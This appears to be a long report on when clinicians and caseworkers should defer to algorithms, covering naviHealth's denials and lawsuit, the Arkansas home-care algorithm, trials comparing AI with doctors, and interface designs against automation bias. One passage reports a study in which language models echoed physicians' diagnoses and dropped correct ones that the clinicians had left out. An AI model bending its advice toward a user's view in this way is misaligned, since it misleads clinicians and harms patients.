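More than four in five denials for skilled nursing facilities were never appealed, though appeals were far more common than the lawsuit alleges. NaviHealth handled half of all requests for these facilities. It denied 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials that were appealed, and UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of its own.

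The Inspector General concluded that some patients had at first been refused care they needed. That seems right, but an insurer can reverse a denial without admitting error. KFF points out that if an insurer upholds its denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the insurer's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals might find it cheaper to give in to every one. This would explain a reversal rate close to 100%, but it would reflect worse on the insurer than honest mistakes, because patients who did not appeal would have lost care through denials the insurer was never prepared to defend.

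Money may explain part of the difference between insurers. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* reports that for-profit plans denied 13% of requests for skilled nursing facilities and non-profit plans denied 8%. The gap in denial rates between naviHealth and other contractors is about the same size, so it could reflect which insurers hire naviHealth as much as how naviHealth reviews requests.

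None of these rates covers patients like Gary Bent, who was already in a facility when payment stopped. STAT found that fast-track appeals against Medicare Advantage insurers' decisions to stop payment in such cases rose from about 96,000 in 2020 to more than 227,000 in 2022, partly because more people had joined these plans. In their July 2026 letter, Blumenthal and Hawley asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients had received cut-off notices since the start of 2023, how many had appealed and won, and how many of those who won had then received another notice. The answers would show whether the Bents' experience was typical.

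### The lawsuit and the official inquiries

The lawsuit is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other families sued in November 2023 and want to represent everyone who lost benefits because of nH Predict.

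The judge dismissed several of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract go ahead. UnitedHealthcare's policy documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the court has to decide whether they did. Both sides would have difficulty with a case in which a physician signed a refusal without reading the notes, because the families would have to show that the software made the decision and the company would have to show that the physician did.

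In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also hand over records of the pay, evaluation and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-acute care. These records could show how much the 1% target mattered to people's jobs. UnitedHealth does not have to reveal the software's source code or data, so the case may not establish how accurate the predictions were, even if it shows how staff used them.

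In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to seek class-action status and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In September, Elkins (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its defence, extended one of the families' deadlines and asked both sides to propose new dates for the rest. No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage.

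In two June 2026 reports, the Inspector General urged Medicare's administrators to find out why so many denials are reversed and why rates differ so much between insurers and contractors. The administrators neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* lists its two recommendations as still open.

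Texas has begun its own investigation into whether UnitedHealth's practices keep Texans from getting necessary care. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced it on 5 October 2026, as Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *Texas attorney general investigates UnitedHealth over care denials*. Paxton has demanded evidence of possible breaches of the state's law on deceptive trade practices. The allegations go well beyond predictions of recovery time, and include payments to nursing homes to keep UnitedHealth's members out of hospital.

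### Arkansas

Arkansas more openly gave an algorithm control over home care. Tammy Dobbs lost 43% of her weekly hours of help when the state let the algorithm, rather than a nurse, set them.

One advantage of a fixed calculation is that two nurses can no longer give the same person different hours. But the nurse who visited Dobbs could not add an hour, even if Dobbs clearly needed it. Arkansas needed no target or script to keep nurses close to the algorithm's answer, because it had taken the decision away from them. NaviHealth's case managers could still approve more days, though doing so could hurt their performance figures. Removing the target might have been enough to let them use their judgement, whereas Arkansas would first have had to give its nurses back the power to decide.

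## When is it right to follow the machine?

NaviHealth and Arkansas both made it hard for staff to depart from an algorithm. How much this harmed patients depends partly on whether the staff would have made better decisions than the algorithm. People make worse decisions than algorithms on some tasks.

### AI alone against doctors with AI

The boldest recent case for deference is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay in the August 2026 issue of the medical journal JAMA. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI already rivals or beats doctors at five tasks: getting relevant information from the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They add that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better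 than the two together, so a doctor who stayed involved to correct the AI's errors would probably make care worse.

Both sides of this debate have a stake in the outcome. Vinod Khosla is a technology investor, and the American Medical Association represents doctors. Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that the association insists in a new framework that doctors remain central to patient care.

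Some of the best evidence for the essay's view comes from Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model*. They gave OpenAI's o1-preview model written cases that doctors had worked through in earlier studies, and compared the median scores:

| | Six diagnostic cases | Five management cases |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 86% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
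| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| Doctors with conventional resources | 74% | 34% |

On the diagnostic cases, doctors using GPT-4 would have scored higher by submitting its answers unchanged. On the management cases, they would have gained almost nothing by doing so, because GPT-4 alone scored about the same as they did. The strength of the argument for deferring to a model can therefore depend on the task. The sets of cases were very small. No doctor in these comparisons could consult o1-preview, the stronger model, so the table cannot show whether doctors using it would score lower than it does alone.

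Brodeur and colleagues also tested a later version, o1, on the records of 79 patients from a Boston emergency department. Using the information available at triage, it gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for two experienced physicians. Nobody used these second opinions to treat a patient. Reported leads are larger for newer systems. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes one that was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

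In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) studied 461 real patient visits to an online urgent care clinic, where an AI questioned the patient by written chat and made recommendations before a doctor took over. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the doctors' in 67.1%, according to a summary by epocrates. They rated the AI's recommendations as better in 20.8% of visits and the doctors' as better in 11.3%, so always following the AI would have improved the recommendation about twice as often as it worsened it.

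Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite this study as evidence that AI beats doctors who have access to AI. But the researchers did not know whether the doctors had looked at the AI's recommendations, so the study may mostly compare AI with doctors working alone. The doctors were also better at adapting when new information came up during the visit.

The physician Robert Wachter accepts that AI will often outperform doctors once somebody has assembled the facts, but he doubts that patients can supply them. He points to the Oxford trial in which people using chatbots did no better than a control group. Emanuel and Baker-Butler, in a reply that Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, object that the trial's participants were describing somebody else's case. They say a person who really had the worst headache of their life would not call it merely bad.

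That is a fair criticism of the trial as a test of patients who speak for themselves, but in care settings someone else often speaks for the patient. For example, the care worker who rang 111 about Christine Clegg described her fatal head injury as a "bump".

Doctors do not always make AI worse. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), an AI model became more accurate when radiologists supported it. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) used past readings of 324 chest X-rays by 159 radiologists to simulate choosing the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist with AI for each case. If radiologists' time cost nothing, choosing case by case scored 0.025 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 than using the best single option for every case. As their time became more expensive, using the AI alone became the best policy.

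### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, tested a limited kind of deference to AI by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI support, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains.

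*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which are found after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
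| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and it did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, and that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

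The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because most of the extra cancers found with AI support would probably not have come to light within two years. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without, a difference of 76, yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI support (82 against 93). Finding the extra cancers early may have saved lives, but some might never have caused harm.

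The MASAI trial makes cancers that the software fails to flag less of a worry. In Taib's small experiment, readers with AI overlooked many such cancers. If that also happened in MASAI, most of the missed cancers that caused symptoms within two years would have counted as interval cancers, yet the number of interval cancers did not rise. However, a radiologist looked at every mammogram. The screening service let the software decide how many radiologists read each one, which is a much smaller step than letting it decide who has cancer.

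### Good advice that goes unused

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first and 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all.

The radiologists may have learned that the tool was good, or they may have stopped checking it. Follow-up scans help a little in telling which. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, both agreed that there was no clot in 54% of later scans within 30 days. The AI may have been right the first time, but treatment can also dissolve a clot, and not every patient has a second scan. Patient mortality did not change as the tool spread.

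Doctors can also miss good advice by not asking for it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of SHAKED, a tool built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, yet use fell from 68% to 30% during the trial. With each extra hour on shift, the odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28%. At that rate, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance four hours later.

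Yesil blames fatigue, which could explain the fall within a shift but not the fall over four weeks, because doctors start each shift fresh. They may have decided that they rarely needed the tool's information. They still turned to it more readily for radiology consultations.

The result seems to conflict with Rosbach's experiment, in which hurried pathologists relied on AI more, but both could arise if pressure pushes people towards whatever takes less work. The pathologists already had the advice on the screen, and using it saved them effort. Emergency doctors had to open another program to see it, so under pressure they may never have looked.

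Patients may not have lost anything when the doctors stopped using SHAKED. In the trial, the average stay was 4.9 hours both in the unit with the tool and in a parallel unit without it. *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (Ynetnews, 2026) reports the developers' claim that the tool cut an hour from the time needed to admit patients, but the trial's comparison is stronger evidence.

Getting people to use a helpful tool can take effort. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) estimates that a language-model assistant at Penda, a chain of clinics in Kenya, would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. Those results depended on fitting the assistant into clinicians' work and encouraging them to use it.

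### Overridden drug alerts

Doctors dismiss most warnings about drug interactions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates between 49% and 96% in different health systems, with a median of 87%. At one medical centre, doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Later review found 92% of them clinically insignificant, so a doctor who dismissed all 48 would have been right about 44 times.

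*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alarms can lead doctors to override alerts out of habit, including those that could prevent harm. The centre replaced its system with a more selective one that produced 75% fewer alerts.

A doctor who overrides an alert does not always disagree with it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which doctors overrode 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides, the doctor's stated reason was a plan to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, though doctors may not always have followed through.

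Prescribers are clearly selective about some of the alerts they override. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, prescribers received warnings about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had been prescribed such painkillers before and 4% of the alerts for patients who had not. A patient's past tolerance of a drug is a reason to continue it, though it does not rule out later harm.

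Making an alert mandatory greatly reduces overrides. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that one hospital's mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, while its warnings stopped 54.2% and its reminders 1%. The mandatory figure reflects required compliance as much as belief in the alerts, and it would be just as high if the alerts were wrong.

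### When overrides raise accuracy

Staff who are free to override a tool will correct some of its errors and spoil some of its right answers. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the tool is right, *d* the share of its errors that staff catch and correct, and *f* the share of its correct advice that they wrongly reject. Then

accuracy with overrides = a − (f × a) + d × (1 − a)

Without overrides, accuracy is simply *a*. Overrides therefore help only if d × (1 − a) is larger than f × a, which is the same as

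d ÷ f > a ÷ (1 − a)

If a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, the threshold is 9. Suppose staff catch 40 of the 100 errors but also reject 27 of the 900 right answers. Then d ÷ f is 40% ÷ 3%, or about 13, and they finish with 913 right answers. If they catch the same number of errors but reject 45 right answers, the ratio is 8 and they finish with 895. In that case, patients would have done better if staff had never overridden the tool.

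A more accurate tool leaves less room for mistaken overrides:

| Tool is right in | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors caught, if staff catch 40% | Right answers staff can reject before overrides do net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 120 | 120 of 700 (17%) |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 40 of 900 (4.4%) |
| 98% | 20 | 8 | 8 of 980 (0.8%) |

The nurses and physicians in Choudhury's pilot study rejected 50% of the wrong recommendations and about 16% of the correct ones. Their rate of correcting wrong recommendations was therefore at most about 3 times their rate of rejecting correct ones, since rejecting a wrong answer does not guarantee finding the right one. Overriding at those rates would help if the tool is right in less than about 76% of cases and do harm if it is more accurate. People might reject less advice from a better tool, so a hospital would have to measure both rates with the tool it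 uses.

The value of *a* also depends on the patient. Toma and Yusupov (2026) argue in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* that these tools work reliably on common cases and fail on rare ones. A tool that is right in 90% of all cases might be right in only 60% of unusual ones, which would lower the threshold from 9 to 1.5 for those cases. Overrides are also more likely to be right when they rest on information the tool never received. A daughter who sees her father's ankles swell five days after the hospital calculated his score has better grounds for an override than a nurse with a vague feeling about him.

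The calculations so far weight all mistakes equally. If wrongly rejecting good advice does *c* times as much harm as accepting bad advice, overrides reduce harm only when d ÷ f exceeds c × a ÷ (1 − a). For drug alerts that are right 8% of the time, that threshold is 0.087 × c, and a doctor who overrides every alert has a d ÷ f ratio of 1. Overriding them all is therefore the better policy unless ignoring a real danger is more than about 11.5 times as harmful as heeding a false alarm, which it easily could be for a fatal interaction.

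### The Allegheny screening tool

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave the staff of its child welfare hotline a tool to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. It predicts whether each child will be removed from home and whether somebody will report the child again. Staff see one score from 1 to 20, the highest of the predictions for the children in the report. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, staff can decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves.

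A technical fault then gave the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of a family's real history, so some scores were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Its data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

Staff chose to investigate 66% of all reports with the mandatory label, but 57% of those that had it only because of the fault. They were even better at spotting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. The visits that followed supported these decisions. Among the investigated families in that range, more than half of those whose score was too low later received services, compared with 15%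 of the others.

They had taken some account of the tool. After its introduction, the chance of investigation rose from 58% to 71% for reports whose correct score merited the mandatory label, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

The 57% is still well above the overall rate, so it is less comforting than it first appears. The wrong label may have led to some needless investigations, though many of those families probably had fairly high correct scores too. A "wrong" score is one that differed from what the model should have produced, and the child may still have been at risk. Staff may also have compensated for the fault without noticing it, by reading the records and reaching their own view.

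They were well placed to do that. They heard the call and could open the county's records, which held the correct history even when the tool had used zeros. Many had learned to screen reports before the tool existed, and they could override most scores on their own authority. De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the records and earlier experience probably mattered, but could not test either. Staff hired since the tool was introduced may never have made these decisions without a score. NHS 111 call handlers lack the records and training to do the same. Case managers at naviHealth had both, but they also had a target to meet.

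The study found no sign that staff followed the tool more strictly for one group of families. After the tool was introduced, the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among reports that merited the mandatory label, the rate rose for both groups, a little more for white children, and did not vary with neighbourhood poverty. These broad averages could hide differences between individual screeners.

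### Following the advice that fits

Judges give more cause for concern. A 2019 study by Alex Albright, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, examined bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received a risk score for each defendant. Judges overrode scores of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely. Both patterns widened the racial gap in who went to jail.

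Researchers call this selective adherence, where people follow advice that fits what they already believe about a group and find reasons to depart from advice that doesn't. The Kentucky figures are what one would expect if judges stereotyped Black defendants as dangerous, but they don't show what any judge believed or what else the judge knew about the case. Selective adherence can also favour leniency. In Maryland, judges were more likely to follow mistaken sentencing recommendations for violent offences when the recommendations were too low than when they were too high.

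This evidence comes from courts and may not apply to care. But a call handler who thinks certain callers exaggerate could accept a "low risk" result for them without hesitation and question it for everyone else.

A service would not detect such a pattern with the override formula unless it applied the formula to each group separately. Suppose the 1,000 cases above consist of two groups of 500, and the tool is right in 450 of each. In the first group, staff catch 30 errors and reject 9 right answers, which leaves 471 right. In the second, they catch 10 and reject 18, which leaves 442. The total is 913, better than the tool's 900, although the second group would have been better off with no overrides.

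## Which interface designs keep people judging for themselves?

Overrides help patients only if staff catch enough of a tool's errors without rejecting too much of its good advice. Software designers can influence both through what the screen shows and when. A design that only makes staff more suspicious could do harm, so how they respond to correct advice matters as much as how they respond to wrong advice.

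### Deciding first and other forced pauses

One remedy is to make people think before they see the answer. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt quick, habitual judgements. Doctors used some of them before AI, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestions on 199 US adults recruited online. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the pictures and suggested replacements, with reasons. One design made participants choose before they saw the suggestion, then let them change their choice. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. In the comparison designs, the suggestion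 and reasons appeared immediately.

When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, participants followed it 64% of the time if the suggestion appeared at once and 48% of the time with a forced pause. The pause also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people working without AI got 49% right on the same questions, so the pause recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

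Accuracy over all the pictures was almost the same with a pause (57%) as without one (56%). Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the pictures, these averages imply that pauses lowered accuracy by roughly 5 points when the AI was right. Participants also found the pauses more complex to use, and people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose software by staff preference could therefore end up with the less safe version. Longer or more frequent pauses are not necessarily better. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) points out that too much disruption can add to mental load and lower performance.

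Clinicians accepted wrong advice least often in studies that asked for their unaided judgement first, but comparing separate studies could not show whether the order was the reason. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) varied the order within one task. The researchers gave 70 US physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other wrote down their own answers, pasted them into the chat along with the case, and revised them after reading the AI's reply.

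Physicians who saw the AI's reply first scored 85%. Those who decided first scored 75% before seeing the reply and 82% after. The 3-point difference between the groups could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Deciding first added about a minute to the ten and a half minutes spent per case, though that difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

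Deciding first was therefore no better in this trial, and possibly worse. But the AI scored close to 90% on its own, and the researchers planted no errors in its advice. If most of the advice is right, a design that makes people keep their own answers tends to lower their scores. The trial does not show which group would have been better at rejecting wrong advice.

The order also affected the AI. It was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers, but its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) reported the same tendency in simulations with 21 configurations of eight models. When the clinician's notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models' lists included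 it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and close to zero for one of the newer models.

When an AI's reply repeats a physician's own idea, the physician may mistake it for a second opinion. A hospital could prevent this by storing the physician's answer and withholding it from the model until the model has produced its own.

Other research on timing seems contradictory. *CODEX Digest* (UCSF CODEX, 2026) describes a randomized experiment, unrelated to AI, in which medical students made more errors and thought less thoroughly when they received misleading information early. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), a radiology trial, cites research in which suggestions helped physicians most before they had formed a hypothesis and very little afterwards.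 Both results make sense if early information has more influence, whether it is right or wrong. Deciding before seeing the tool's suggestion would then help most when the tool is often wrong.

### Explanations and citations

Explanations are meant to let people check a recommendation instead of taking it on trust, but they have often failed to do so. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm. Romeo and Conti concluded from 35 studies that explanations can make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust.

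Language models can explain their reasoning in ordinary sentences, which might make it easier to check. Spitzer's team randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan.

| | One diagnosis, little or no explanation | Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning |
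|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% for the first on the list | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working without AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |
| Followed a right diagnosis | 81% to 90% | 75% to 88% | 91% to 94% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was itself correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

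Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists find the model's errors. The table supports this when the reasoning is compared with a list of five diagnoses, but not when it is compared with a single diagnosis and almost no explanation, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with either one. The reasoning seems mainly to have persuaded them to accept correct advice, and the advice that came with it was also correct more often. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three types of output were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

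The result for lists is more worrying, because doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, so that a radiologist stops looking for a sixth. But GPT-4 put a wrong diagnosis first in only seven of the 20 cases, so a few unusual cases could account for much of the effect.

Citations seem easier to check than reasoning, since a doctor can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions unaided. The physicians then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

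In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases (92%) where they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 (35%) where they thought at least one did. Citations helped when the physician started with a wrong answer and the AI was right. Physicians switched to the AI's answer in 77% of these cases when they thought a source supported it and 34% when they thought none did.

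The researchers did not assign supportive sources at random. Physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more willing to say that a source backed it, so the gap probably overstates the effect of the citation. Deciding first also had limits in this experiment, because the physicians had all recorded their own answers but still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers (35%). The dermatologists in Küper's study, who saw only a rating, gave up 14%.

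### Showing how reliable the advice is

A tool can also show users how much to trust its advice. Buçinca's experiment included a version that showed the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was uncertain. This version did not work measurably better than showing the AI's reasons alone.

A more elaborate display did better with physicians. The team in Pakistan that had tested faulty ChatGPT advice on AI-trained physicians then tested a remedy, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). A nudge is a change in presentation that steers people without limiting their choices. All 72 physicians assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of these recommendations.

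Half of the trial's design added two cues to the recommendations. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. The other was a traffic light for each case, based on three language models' ratings of the recommendation. According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but under 100%, and green if it was 100%.

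Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it does not show whether the cues also made physicians less likely to follow correct advice. It also does not separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure.

The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look more reliable than it would be in a hospital. A language model may spot a mistake that a researcher inserted but miss one that it would have made itself. If all three models were wrong about the same fact, the light could be green beside a wrong answer. A test with the models' own errors would show how often this happens.

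### Withholding doubtful advice

Some designers prefer to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong, an approach called selective prediction. Researchers have usually estimated its benefits by simulation, assuming that when the software withholds a prediction, people decide exactly as they would without the software.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. The cases came from real patients with acute respiratory failure, which causes severe shortness of breath. Its three common causes are pneumonia, which needs antibiotics; heart failure, which needs drugs that remove fluid; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which needs steroids. A patient can have more than one of these, so each case required three treatment decisions.

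Every clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. For those six, 125 clinicians saw a score for each of the three causes, whether or not it was correct. The other 134 saw only some of the scores. In place of the rest was the message "the model defers to you". The researchers knew the right diagnoses and withheld every wrong prediction, plus a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system. Their main results cover only the decisions on which the software withheld its prediction or would have done so:

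| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding a prediction was better than showing a wrong one, because clinicians gave fewer unneeded treatments and missed about as many needed ones. But clinicians missed 42 of every 100 needed treatments when the software withheld its prediction, compared with 31 when they worked alone. That increase was statistically significant, although the 7-point drop in overall accuracy was not. The researchers note that in these patients a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

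Clinicians may have read the missing score as reassurance. Suppose a breathless patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the screen shows heart failure as likely but gives no score for pneumonia. The doctor can explain the breathlessness by heart failure alone, and may prescribe the drug for that without the antibiotic. Jabbour and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, either of which would produce an omission error: people may take a missing score to mean "no", or the causes on display may come to mind more easily than the one left out.

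A clearer message might not solve this. Participants could not continue until they confirmed that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should assess it themselves. They also had to rate the likelihood of all three causes in every case, so they could not forget the missing one.

The 66 nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the study reacted more strongly to the software than the physicians did. Wrong predictions lowered their accuracy by 18 percentage points, and withholding those predictions restored 13 points. Physicians lost 10 points and regained 2. When the software withheld its prediction, the share of needed treatments that clinicians missed rose by about 10 points in both groups, but by only 2 points among clinicians who had used decision support before. These comparisons are exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and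 more likely to be physicians.

A real system would be worse at choosing which predictions to hide, because it cannot look up the right diagnosis. It would show some wrong predictions and withhold more of the correct ones. But a hospital could pair each missing score with an instruction, such as a test to order, which this experiment did not include.

### Warnings that lose their effect

The traffic-light trial lasted one session of about 75 minutes. A nurse might see the same light thousands of times a year, and studies of other prompts suggest that their effect can fade.

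*Professional role and hierarchy shape adherence to electronic alerts* examined alerts that appeared when hospital staff reordered a laboratory test too soon. Staff cancelled only 11.9% of the flagged orders, and the rate fell over time. Heads of service cancelled 19.9%, while residents (doctors in training) cancelled 9.6%. Nurses rated the alerts as more useful than physicians did, but staff can ignore an alert even when it seems useful.

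Staff can also stop noticing paper prompts. In *Brief education and nudging to facilitate TENS use in postoperative care*, staff had visual reminders around them for 12 weeks to offer patients TENS, a form of pain relief that uses mild electrical pulses. One staff member described the reminders as "blending into the environment". Prompts can also work in a pilot but fail in a full trial. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* concerns prompts in patients' records that improved adherence to a diabetes guideline by about 5 points in a pilot at two clinics but had no effect in the full trial.

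None of these prompts warned staff about AI advice, so they are only indirect evidence, but they suggest that a hospital should measure the effect of a warning again after several months. It could also keep warnings rare, since a light that is orange for most patients gives staff little reason to look harder at any one patient.

### Training

Training requires no change to the software, but there is little evidence that it works by itself. In the 2025 trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, faulty AI advice lowered physicians' scores even after a 20-hour course. A later talk summary, Qazi (2026), *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, describes the result as a 14-point drop relative to "unassisted physicians", but the trial's comparison group had error-free AI advice.

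*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports that 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses more accurately after using a chatbot than before. All of them had first heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, so the exercise measured the chatbot's benefit rather than the lecture's.

Vinas and colleagues found that physicians still believed a meaningless AI label after seeing 60 patients' outcomes, which suggests that practice with feedback may not be enough. Better training would probably include cases in which the tool is wrong in recognisable ways, so that staff learn both that they should check its advice and when to do so. Researchers would have to test this by comparing trained and untrained staff on both right and wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier clinical research in which measures applied at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than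 education did.

### How the designs compare

| Design and study | With wrong advice | With right advice | Time cost | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced pauses, Buçinca and colleagues | Followed 48%, against 64% | Accuracy roughly 5 points lower, as implied by the averages | 30 seconds in the version with a wait | 199 laypeople choosing food online |
| Deciding first, Everett and colleagues | No planted errors | Not separated; 8.9 points lower on diagnosis and next steps overall | About a minute per case | 70 US physicians, written cases |
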